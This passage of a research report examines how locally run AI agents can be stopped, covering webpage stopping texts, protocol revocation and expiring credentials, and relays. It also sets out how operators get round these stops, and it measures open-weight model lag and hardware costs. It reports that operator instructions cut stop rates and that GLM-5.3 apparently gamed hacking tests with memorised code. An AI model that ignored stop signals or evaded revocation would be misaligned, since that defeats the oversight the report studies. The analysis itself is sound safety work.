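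Local agents stopped less often than the closed GPT-5.2. Averaged over the four texts, the stop rate was 46% for GPT-5.2, 26% for Qwen3.6, 19% for the Qwen stripped of its refusals and 9% for Gemma 4. An operator can lower the rate further with a sentence of instructions. On Grok-4.3, the tuned text stopped 71% of all runs by the ordinary agent, but 31% when the operator had told the agent to ignore such signals. Stripping a model's refusals mattered less than one might expect. The tuned text still halted 39% of runs by the stripped Qwen, although the legal warning halted almost none.

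The texts also stopped harmless agents. GPT-5.2 completed 79% of 250 legitimate tasks with none of the texts on the page, 22% with the tuned text, and under 2% with the hidden command or the legal warning. A site that used the stronger texts everywhere would shut out nearly every agent. Lee and colleagues suggest placing them only where harm is concentrated, such as on payment pages.

The halt rates are upper limits for real use because the researchers ensured that every agent saw the stopping text on the second page it visited. Each combination ran only once, and the test of harmless agents used one model. Lee and colleagues regard stopping texts as a stopgap until sites have an authenticated channel for stating rules that agents must honour. Such a channel would still depend on agents obeying it unless the site also turned away agents that did not use it.

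### Stops that other parties enforce

A protocol can support four kinds of enforced stop. The table lists them alongside the cancel message, with times from NANDA's design where available.

| Stop | Who acts | What others must do | Longest delay | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel message | The agent that delegated the task | Nothing, but the receiving agent must comply | Usually seconds | The operator's software ignores it |
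| Revoked identity | The issuer of the credential | Check the issuer's list before dealing with the agent | The age of the checker's copy of the list | Others don't check, or the agent gets a new identity |
| Expiring credential | The issuer, by declining to renew | Refuse credentials that are out of date | The credential's remaining life, often under 5 minutes | The issuer hasn't noticed the harm and renews |
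| Removal from a directory | The directory's operator | Look the agent up again instead of keeping its address | The life of a saved record, 1 hour in NANDA's example | The agent makes contact first, or others have its address |
| Refusal by a relay | The relay's owner | Nothing, if every message passes through the relay | The next message | The agents find another route |

Raskar and colleagues aim to use a public status list to make revocation take effect less than a second after the issuer's decision. That speed depends on every counterpart checking the list at every request. An agent that downloads the list once an hour can keep dealing with a revoked agent for up to an hour.

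An expiring credential needs regular renewal, 288 times a day if it lasts five minutes. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) describes NANDA's credentials as often lasting less than five minutes. If counterparts check both the credential's expiry and a revocation list, the longest delay in stopping a revoked agent is the credential's life or the interval between list refreshes, whichever is shorter. If they check only when a session opens, the delay can grow by the length of the session. With five-minute credentials, a list refreshed every ten minutes and a one-hour session, a revoked agent could continue for up to 65 minutes. However, when credentials are short, an outage at the issuer would cut off all of its honest agents within minutes, so an issuer has a reason to make them last longer.

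Removing the invoice agent from a directory would do little to stop it, because a directory helps others find an agent and the invoice agent finds its own victims. Removal would do more against an agent that sold something harmful to other agents, since its customers need to find it.

A relay can block a sender immediately and for everyone. Moltbook can do this because all its posts pass through one company's website. NANDA also lets a company make its agents reachable only through its own agent store, which can then turn callers away. An agent's record in NANDA can also name a routing service, which directs callers to the right copy of the agent and can limit traffic that looks abnormal. This service resembles a relay but would not serve as a stop, because a fraudster could name one that he runs himself.

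A peer-to-peer design removes the relay and may remove the directory. It can keep signed identities, since any agent can check a signature without a central server. It can also keep shared revocation lists, since these are files that anyone can pass on, and the issuer's signature reveals any alteration. End-to-end encryption, which ANP provides, would stop a relay from reading messages, but either end can still refuse the other.

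Designers can also add central admission to a protocol that has no relay. The *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) describes a layer that can work alongside A2A, MCP and ANP. Other agents can discover an agent, under the network's policy, only after an authorised registrar submits its identity and a root authority accepts it. The agents still exchange tasks over A2A or another protocol. Designers can therefore decide separately who carries messages and who admits agents, and an enforced stop depends much more on admission.

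### One revocation, with a directory and without

Suppose several small firms now use purchasing agents that accept bills from other agents over a protocol. The invoice agent in the spare room has been billing these firms for toner, and at noon one of them complains.

Under a design like NANDA's, a certifying body has given the invoice agent a five-minute credential as a supplier's billing agent. The body then puts the agent's identity on its revocation list and stops renewing the credential, and the directory removes the agent's record. Firm A's purchasing agent checks the list at each request, so it refuses the next invoice. Firm B's agent checks credentials only when it opens a session, and it opened a one-hour session at 11:58, so it accepts invoices until 12:58. Firm C's agent checks nothing and keeps paying. Removing the directory record doesn't affect any of the three firms, because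 the invoice agent already has their addresses.

A design like ANP's has no certifying body by default. The invoice agent's identifier depends on a file on a website its operator set up. The firm that complained can block the identifier at once. The website's host can take down the file, which makes new handshakes fail, but tokens that firms have already issued will work until they expire. Other firms know nothing about the complaint. If their trade association publishes a signed list of blocked identifiers and the purchasing agents fetch it every ten minutes, firm A's agent refuses by 12:10. Firm B's agent still accepts invoices until 12:58, and firm C's agent still pays.

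The missing directory makes no difference to any of the three firms. Firm A's agent may refuse up to ten minutes later under the second design, but only because it fetches a list at intervals instead of consulting one at each request. The larger difference is how quickly the operator can return. Under the second design, if the firms accept anyone who isn't on the list, he can register another web address, create a new key and return the same afternoon with a clean identifier. Under the first design, he has to wait for the certifying body to complete its checks and issue a new credential. Similarly, when a hosting company expels a customer, the ban is more effective the longer it takes the customer to start again.

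That obstacle comes from the firms' own rule about whose credentials they accept. The directory doesn't create it, since Raskar and colleagues envisage an index open to individuals and unaffiliated businesses, and their scheme allows an agent to certify itself. A firm may insist on certain issuers, or on at least two independent audits of the agent. Firms that use ANP could adopt a similar rule, with issuers of their choice. Without such a rule, a list of bad identities stops only fraudsters who don't create a new one.

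Such a rule gives issuers a lot of power over honest people. If an issuer refused a legitimate small business, or revoked its agent by mistake, every firm that relied on the issuer would turn the business away. Perez notes a related problem with escalator stop buttons, which anyone can press without cause, and the sudden halt can injure riders. Hu and Rong want governance through protocols to meet conditions that include transparency and a way to contest decisions. A shared revocation list would need both, and someone to answer appeals quickly. If several issuers competed, a wrongly rejected business could apply to another one, but a fraudster could do the same.

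### Ways round the protocol

An operator can avoid a protocol's stop by modifying their copy of the protocol, getting a new identity, or leaving the protocol.

An operator can easily modify the software because the specifications and much of the code are public. This defeats cancel messages and any other stop that relies on the agent to obey it. It doesn't help against a purchasing agent that checks signatures, which will refuse a modified copy that can't produce a valid credential. But if the invoice agent and its accomplice both run copies without the checks, no third party in the protocol can stop them. They may not even need to modify the software. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) describes a layer of ANP in which two agents negotiate which standard to use for an interaction, so accomplices could agree on one that has no stop.

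Revocation fails when an agent can easily get a new identity. Hu and Rong describe operators ranging from those with verified names to anonymous ones nobody can trace. They also cite an argument by Douglas and colleagues that software agents don't have stable identities in the human sense, because people can copy, edit and run them in many places at once. Revoking the identity of one copy leaves the others running under different names. One answer is to tie each agent's identity to a person or company, which is harder to duplicate.

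Alan Chan and colleagues have developed that idea in two papers. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session, so that others can look up information about an instance before dealing with it. One motivation is that people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted for systems that make payments or contact real people, and the invoice agent does both. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues more broadly that society needs shared systems outside the agents, as well as changes to how agents behave. Some of these systems would attribute an agent's actions to a person or company, and others would shape its dealings or help to detect and repair harm. Unlike training, they don't depend on the model behaving well, so they are better suited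 to open weights.

But a protocol can stop only the agents that need to use it. The invoice agent could go back to emailing human bookkeepers, who have no credential to check and may not suspect that an agent wrote the invoice. The bypass probability is the chance that an agent or its operator avoids a protocol's stop by not using the protocol. It is probably close to 1 for toner invoices today, since most small firms would find it odd to refuse a bill for arriving by email.

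Agents could gain less by avoiding the protocol if the services they use were available only through it. If a bank let agents start payments only with a credential from a recognised issuer, or a supplier took orders only from identified agents, an agent outside the protocol would lose access to those services. Each service would have to give up business from unidentified agents, which may be costly while few agents have credentials. It would also have to deal with agents that pose as people on its ordinary web pages. Preventing this would mean asking people for proof of identity too. Banks already do, but a toner supplier or a small firm that receives email is unlikely to.

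## How far open-weight models trail the best closed models

If an operator replaces a closed model with a downloaded one, the model provider can no longer stop his agent, but he usually has to accept an older level of capability. That makes no difference for toner invoices. For work near the limit of what AI can do, he has to wait until somebody publishes the weights of a good enough model. Recent measurements of this wait, called the capability lag, range from about two to ten months.

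### How to compute a lag

An open-weight model's lag on a test is the time from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high to the release of the open-weight model.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, the Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 20 April 2026, scores 151.60. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-5.1, released on 13 November 2025, scores 149.71. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.45. By this measure, Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind.

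The best closed score rises in steps, so a small change in an open model's score can move its lag by months. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 149.9, its match would have been GPT-5 and its lag more than eight months. Epoch's margin of error for the model is much wider than such a change, running from 148.44 to 159.28. At the top of that range, Kimi K2.6 would have had no lag, because no closed model in Epoch's table had reached 159.28 by 20 April. The errors for different models are probably related, which makes the comparison more reliable than the range suggests, but the lag for a single model is still a rough figure.

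Averages are steadier. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its index. For the period since January 2026, it estimated four months, or 8 points. This is weak evidence that the lag grew, partly because Epoch recalculated its scores in between. The score for OpenAI's o3, for example, rose from 144.16 in the October table to 147.27 in the later one, although the model had not changed.

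A lag computed this way measures how long ago the best closed model was only as good as today's best open one. It doesn't predict when an open model will match today's best closed one, because no one can measure that delay until an open model catches up.

### Five lags for one model

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Several groups then compared this same model with closed models in different ways, so the differences between their results come from the tests.

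The first of AISI's two tests of hacking ability was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty.

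AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model must plan and carry out a 32-step attack by itself, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as the older Opus 4.5.

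The network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model would probably get less far in a well-defended company. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few such networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it can't hack past a particular step or because it loses track of a long task. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

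The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that also tests models. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff combined results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models using item response theory, a method psychologists developed for scoring exams. The method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the whole table of results. The chance that the model solves the task is

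p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model solves a task half the time when its ability score equals the task's difficulty score. CAISI scales the scores so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model scoring 400 points higher would solve the same task about 91% of the time. Because the method estimates each task's difficulty, it can compare models tested on somewhat different sets of tasks, and solving a hard task raises a model's score more than solving an easy one.

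CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, in a compressed form that Z.ai itself seems to use for customers, so it measured the performance any operator with enough hardware would get. The model matched GPT-5.2 overall and, in a separate calculation for hacking, matched Opus 4.6.

The fifth comparison uses the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) computed the lag of the 23 open models, out of 324, that had beaten all earlier open ones.

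| Test of GLM-5.2 | Who compared | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| 70 narrow hacking tasks | AISI | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Combined hacking benchmarks | CAISI | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Combined general benchmarks | CAISI | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| "The Last Ones" | AISI | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

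AISI's range of four to seven months comes from the two rows with its name. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was only 2.2 months behind on the Intelligence Index and five months behind on AISI's narrow tasks. But on "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

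Edwards predicted in February that within a year or two hobbyists might run a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 on their own machines. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 on Epoch's index in April, and GLM-5.2 equalled it on AISI's network in June. People could therefore download a model of that level within about seven months of Opus 4.5's release, but few hobbyists own a machine that can run one.

### Why the results disagree

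In AISI's tests, open models trail the best closed models by longer on long jobs than on short ones. Unlike a narrow task, which needs one skill, a long job requires an agent to notice its own mistakes, remember what it has tried and choose what to do next, and one failure can end the run. Most harmful agents would be doing long jobs, so lags measured on short questions probably understate how far open models trail when an agent has to work alone.

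Across 17 benchmarks with results for both open and closed models, open models in the first half of 2026 trailed by roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, sometimes by accident, and a model's score then overstates its ability on new problems. Some of the extra lag on private tests may instead come from poor hosting, since people who keep their questions private often rent open models from third-party hosts, and a host that runs a model badly lowers its score.

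CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern without that problem. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of repair jobs from real software projects, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. The gap may be wider partly because PortBench is harder and leaves more room between strong models. But Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, while CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

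Hacking tests can also reward memorisation, because many past attacks are public. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 long attack scenarios in tests by the security company Irregular. Irregular found that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. A high score on known flaws therefore doesn't show that a model can find new ones. Memorised code can still damage targets that have the old flaw, but it does less against those whose owners have kept up with repairs.

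The lag also depends on which closed models are counted. Most of these comparisons include only publicly available models, although developers may have stronger ones they haven't released. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected defenders. The lag is longer if measured from April than from when the public can first use a model of that level. The April date is more useful for software maintainers, because some of them could start finding and repairing flaws with the model then.

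### The newest open models

Open-weight developers published several stronger models in the second half of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lags on the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis keeps fixed so that models from different years can be compared. Moonshot's Kimi K3, published in the summer, was 95 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out.

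CAISI found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In a July assessment, GLM-5.2 had scored about 21%, but Opus 4.8 had scored 38% and GPT-5.5 41%.

GLM-5.3 followed in late August, and its measured lag depends on the kind of test. The KrASIA article on its launch cites FrontierSWE, a test of difficult programming projects, which then ranked GLM-5.3 second, behind only Claude Fable 5. This would suggest a small lag in programming. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared it with closed models on Epoch's index for hacking alone and found a lag of six to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the institute's findings, also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about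 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Invoice fraud needs neither hacking nor this kind of visual reasoning, but the furniture result suggests that open models may be closest in programming.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, write in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without help, and that models with this ability "have now arrived", five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in this argument, though CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Fasano and colleagues date the arrival of an ability, while Barry compares scores, so GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks, as Mythos Preview can, and still succeed less often.

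Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest recent lag. When Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. Raschka gives both figures. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

Ergo scored the same as Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, no model with an equal score was available to download, but one has been since November. An operator with enough hardware who lost access to Fable 5 today could switch to Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo and lose little general ability, at least as this index measures it. The operator's agent might still be worse at hacking, where open-weight models seem to be further behind.

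### Months behind and points behind

If the best closed score rises at a steady r points a month and open models are L months behind, the gap in points is r × L. Suppose open models always trail by four months. The gap is 4 points if closed models gain one point a month, and 8 if they gain two. The gap in points can therefore widen while the lag in months stays constant or even shrinks.

Progress is uneven, so the gap in index points and the lag in time can grow at different rates. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, the best closed model on Epoch's index was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.73, about 6 points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.35, and the gap grew to almost 8 points while the lag grew by three days. Epoch compares its average gap of 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI took more than eight months to cover. Someone who read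 the points as time would conclude that open models were twice as far behind as the four months Epoch measured.

In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, equal to a closed model from 3.4 months before, but Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which scored 60, a week earlier. If Anthropic had waited a month, GLM-5.2 would have trailed by the same number of months but fewer points. By November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* put Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on the index and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, so the difference between the 9-point gap in June and the 18-point gap in November doesn't establish a trend.

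Which measure matters depends on the harm. Some harms require only a certain level of skill, so the date when a downloadable model reaches that level matters, and further progress at the frontier doesn't make the local agent less dangerous. In a contest, such as an attacker's agent against a defender's, the gap in points matters more, because defenders can use the best closed models.

The analyst firm RedMonk judges models by whether they are good enough to be useful, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese news article about its analysis. Its standard is the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025, which it thinks open-weight models matched in April 2026, or in July at the latest. That is a lag of five to eight months, based on a judgement about usefulness rather than a score.

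### Whether the lag will last

Extrapolations of this lag have a poor record. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to the lags on the Intelligence Index and found that they would reach zero on 3 December 2026, but he didn't believe this result. When he repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months, and he traced much of the improvement on the Index to coding. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

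Raschka's history shows no clear trend either. At release, Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days (July 2024), DeepSeek-R1 by 130 days (January 2025), Kimi K3 by 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro by 64 days. AISI found that the lag on hacking narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch's average lag on general capability grew by a month. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits models from a particular era, so measuring all models with a single set of benchmarks is misleading. Old models score near zero on new tests and new models all score near the top of old ones, so the measured lag means little in either case.

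Predictions about the lag therefore depend more on how developers make and release open models than on fitted trend lines. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese companies made much of their progress through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, though several of them deny it. If they did rely on it, they would always trail somewhat, because they can't distil a closed model until they can query it. Closed developers can also make distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and closed developers increasingly hide the reasoning their models write before answering.

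Chip supply is another constraint. Chinese companies have rented American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and the US Department of Commerce has tightened its rules on such rentals. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed releases as a result. It also cites Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days in November doesn't support that forecast so far. But Moonshot may have done most of that model's training before the new rules took effect, so the models of 2027 will be a better test. DeepSeek is moving its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

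Chip rules and distillation defences mostly affect Chinese developers, who make nearly all of the largest open-weight models, according to @IT. An American company also published a strong one, Ergo, although it trailed the best closed models by about three months more than Kimi K3.1 Pro did. China supports several open-weight developers, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion. In July the White House threatened to bar American companies from using Chinese models, and 235 companies eventually signed a letter against restrictions on open models.

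Developers may also stop publishing weights. Meta released Llama 2's weights the day it announced the model, but took 96 days for Llama 3.1, and its newer Muse Spark is closed. RedMonk finds that such delays are getting longer overall and that the reason is shifting from safety reviews to commercial motives. Training a large model is expensive, and releasing its weights lets other hosts sell access to it more cheaply. Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen model while publishing a much smaller one under a permissive licence.

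A delay between a model's hosted release and the publication of its weights affects local agents more than the usual figures suggest. Suppose a company releases a hosted model 60 days after the closed model it equals, then publishes the weights 90 days later. Customers of the hosted version wait 60 days, and operators of local agents wait 150. If the company never publishes the weights, those operators have to use models whose weights its rivals have released.

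## What hardware a capable local agent needs

To run a downloaded model in a local agent, an operator needs a machine with enough memory to hold the model and enough speed to finish the agent's work in a useful time. Two formulas roughly estimate both requirements.

### Memory and speed

A computer running a model normally keeps all its parameters in fast memory. The space they need is

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8,

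plus room for the context, which is the text the model works from: its instructions, the conversation so far and the results its tools have returned. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. At that precision MiniMax M3, an open-weight model with 428 billion parameters, takes about 855 GB, according to Unsloth's *MiniMax M3*, a guide from a company that makes compressed versions of models. Quantisation means storing the parameters with fewer bits, which saves memory but makes each number less exact.

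Speed depends on how much of that memory the processor has to read for each token. Many large models consist of separate networks, called experts, and use only a few of them at a time. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 128 experts and uses four of them and a shared one at each step, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The parameters a model uses to produce a token are its active parameters, and the processor has to read all of them from memory. So

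tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token,

where bandwidth is the number of bytes the processor can read from memory in a second.

Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 to 52 billion are active, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 525 GB, but with 49 billion active parameters, a machine reads only 24.5 GB per token. The machine still has to hold the whole model because the next token may use different experts.

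The real 4-bit file is larger, about 610 GB or 4.6 bits per parameter according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, probably because it keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. Mistral's description of the finished model also gives a higher count of active parameters, 52 billion. With both corrections, a machine reads about 30 GB per token.

The largest desktop computer Apple sells, the Mac Studio with an M5 Ultra chip, has up to 512 GB of memory and reads it at 1.2 TB a second, according to Digital Trends' *Apple’s M5 Ultra Mac Studio gets a huge AI boost* (2026). The 610 GB file is too big for one machine but fits on two linked together. If each holds half of the model, every token passes through one and then the other, so the pair is no faster than a single machine with enough memory would be. That limits the pair to 1,200 ÷ 24.5, or about 49 tokens a second, and about 40 with the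 corrected figures. Linked machines can also divide the work within each step, and Apple says four of them run models up to three times faster than one.

An operator with a single 512 GB machine could use one of the smaller 2-bit versions of Mistral Large 4, which take 302 to 378 GB. But Lautier notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much ability the model loses to compression.

The speed formula gives an upper limit, and some models run far below it. In *model-bank*, todie tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on Nvidia's RTX 5090 card. At 4 bits, the card must read 1.5 GB per token and can read about 1.8 TB a second, so the limit is about 1,200 tokens a second. The measured speed was 58, or 99 with a technique that predicts several tokens at once. This is one user's test, but it shows that when a model has few active parameters,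 work other than reading memory can take up most of the time. Reading memory should take a larger share of the time for Mistral Large 4, so half the limit, or 20 tokens a second, is a reasonable guess for the two Macs.

### How long one task takes

Suppose an agent works on a task for 300 steps. It starts with OpenClaw's opening prompt, which is about 14,600 tokens long before the user types anything, according to the documentation of SwarmLLM, a program for running models on pooled home computers. At each step the model writes 1,000 tokens and its tools return another 1,000, which adds 2,000 tokens to the context. The harness resends the whole context at every step, so over the full task the model takes in 94 million tokens, close to the 100 million that AISI allowed for each run on its simulated company network.

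A computer takes in text faster than it writes, because it can process many known tokens together. Suppose the two Macs take in 400 tokens a second and write 20. If they reprocess the whole history at every step, the task takes 2.9 days. But software for running models can store its work on earlier text and process only what is new. The Macs then take in 314,000 tokens in 13 minutes and write 300,000 in a little over four hours, so the task takes about four and a half hours.

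The model spends most of that time generating tokens, so one that reasons at length is much slower. If it generated 10,000 tokens at each step, and the harness then deleted the reasoning to save room, generation alone would take 1.7 days.

Renting the same model is far cheaper for a single agent. Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens of new input, $0.07 for reused input and $2.10 for output, so the 300-step task would cost about $7.40. Two 512 GB Macs cost $44,598 before electricity, enough to rent the model for about 6,000 such tasks. The Macs would need three years of continuous work to finish that many, running one agent at a time. An operator who cares mainly about cost will therefore rent the largest models, so a host will be able to stop the agent. People who buy hardware for one such agent must value something else, such as privacy, a model that never changes, or freedom from a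 provider.

### What each price buys

Large local models have become more expensive to run because the price of memory has risen sharply. In March 2025 a 512 GB Mac Studio cost $9,499. The equivalent now costs $22,299, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026). Upgrading from 96 GB to 512 GB used to cost about $9.62 per extra gigabyte and now costs about $37.26. By May 2026 Apple had stopped selling the older model with more than 96 GB, and the new 512 GB version only went on sale in late October. Pandey (2026), in *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price*, notes that two 256 GB machines now cost less than one with 512 GB.

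The table lists a strong open-weight model for each size of machine, at 4 bits unless noted. The Mac prices for 128 GB and 256 GB come from Engadget's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* and include 2 TB of storage. The tests differ from row to row, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models.

| Machine | Price | Open-weight model | Memory for the weights | Result on an agent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
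| Laptop with 32 GB | Many people already own one | Qwen3.6-27B, slowly | 13.5 GB | 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified |
| Graphics card with 24 or 32 GB | Under $2,500 for 32 GB in August 2025 | Qwen3.6-27B | 13.5 GB | 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified |
| Mac Studio, 128 GB | $5,899 | GLM-5.3-Flash at 2 bits | 80 GB | Unknown at 2 bits |
| Mac Studio, 256 GB | $11,299 | GLM-5.3-Flash | 160 GB | 74% on CyberGym-E2E-AA |
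| Mac Studio, 512 GB | $22,299 | GLM-5.3 | 377 GB | 40% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| Server with several data-centre GPUs | Typically tens of thousands of dollars per GPU | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 500 GB | 79% on CyberGym-E2E-AA |

The table uses SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair; CyberGym-E2E-AA, which tests security work from start to finish; and Terminal-Bench, in which a model types commands to complete a task. Most of the published scores come from less compressed versions of the models than an operator would run at home, so they are probably somewhat too high for these machines.

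An ordinary laptop reads roughly 100 GB of memory a second. Qwen3.6-27B uses all 27 billion parameters for every token, so it can generate at most 7 tokens a second there. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is larger but more practical, because it reads a ninth as much per token. Neoteric (2026), an anonymous blog, says it runs in 22 GB of memory. Much smaller models are a poor choice for agents. SwarmLLM's documentation warns that they call tools unreliably. It also says that OpenClaw's opening prompt takes 5 GB of memory even with a model of only 3 billion parameters, and that together they fill an 8 GB laptop graphics card.

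A 32 GB graphics card probably costs more in late 2026 than the table lists, since the memory shortage has affected personal computers generally. In the talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) said that even the RTX 3090, a 24 GB card from 2020, was selling for more than its original price. Osman runs a company that sells software for local AI.

A machine with 128 GB of memory can hold GLM-5.3-Flash compressed to 2 bits and still have room for the context, but how much ability the model loses is unknown. Mistral Small 4 might be a safer choice. It has 119 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, according to Mistral. It takes about 60 GB at 4 bits.

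Above 256 GB, spending more on a machine adds little capability. On the Intelligence Index, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42, the full GLM-5.3 scored 45 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46, according to Tom's Hardware. Moving from GLM-5.3-Flash to the full GLM-5.3 doubles the price of the machine for three points. GLM-5.3-Flash is also faster, because it has 18 billion active parameters and the full model has 40 billion. On an M5 Ultra, its limit is 133 tokens a second, compared with 60 for GLM-5.3. KIberblick gives a minimum of 217 GB for GLM-5.3, which implies about 2.3 bits per parameter, so running it on a 256 GB machine may erase its advantage over the smaller model.

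The largest models need a server. Mistral recommends four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre GPUs for the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4, according to Lautier, and all the examples in the model's documentation use eight GPUs. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take 1,400 GB at 4 bits, yet it scored one point below GLM-5.3 on the index. An operator could install the weights on rented GPUs, but the agent would no longer be local.

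### One gaming card and the frontier

For people who can run the largest open models, the lag behind the best closed ones is about four months, but it is longer for people with less powerful hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that fit on a single RTX 5090 matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a new version of Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, released on 29 July 2025, scored 53 on the Intelligence Index. The first closed model in Epoch's data to score at least that high was OpenAI's o3-mini, released on 30 January, so the lag was six months.

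Epoch cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Results on individual tests fit this warning. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, the lag was six or seven months on the Intelligence Index and on two fixed sets of exam questions, but 12 months on LMArena, where people ask their own questions and compare two models' answers.

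Epoch AI's list of its work on open models included no repeat of this measurement as of the end of October 2026. The best later evidence is Neoteric's comparison of two models released in April 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%. A year earlier the gap had been more than 25 points. Anthropic had reported the same 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so by this test a model that fits on one card was about seven months behind.

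The lag is probably longer than seven months for most agent work, since lags tend to look shorter on public tests such as this one. Qwen3.6-27B scored higher than the 75.3% that CAISI measured for GLM-5.2, a model with more than 25 times as many parameters, though the two tests may have used different set-ups. Osman said in his talk that Qwen3.6-27B beat a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model only a few months older, but the published results show the larger model still ahead on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. The small model seems to have caught up mainly in programming.

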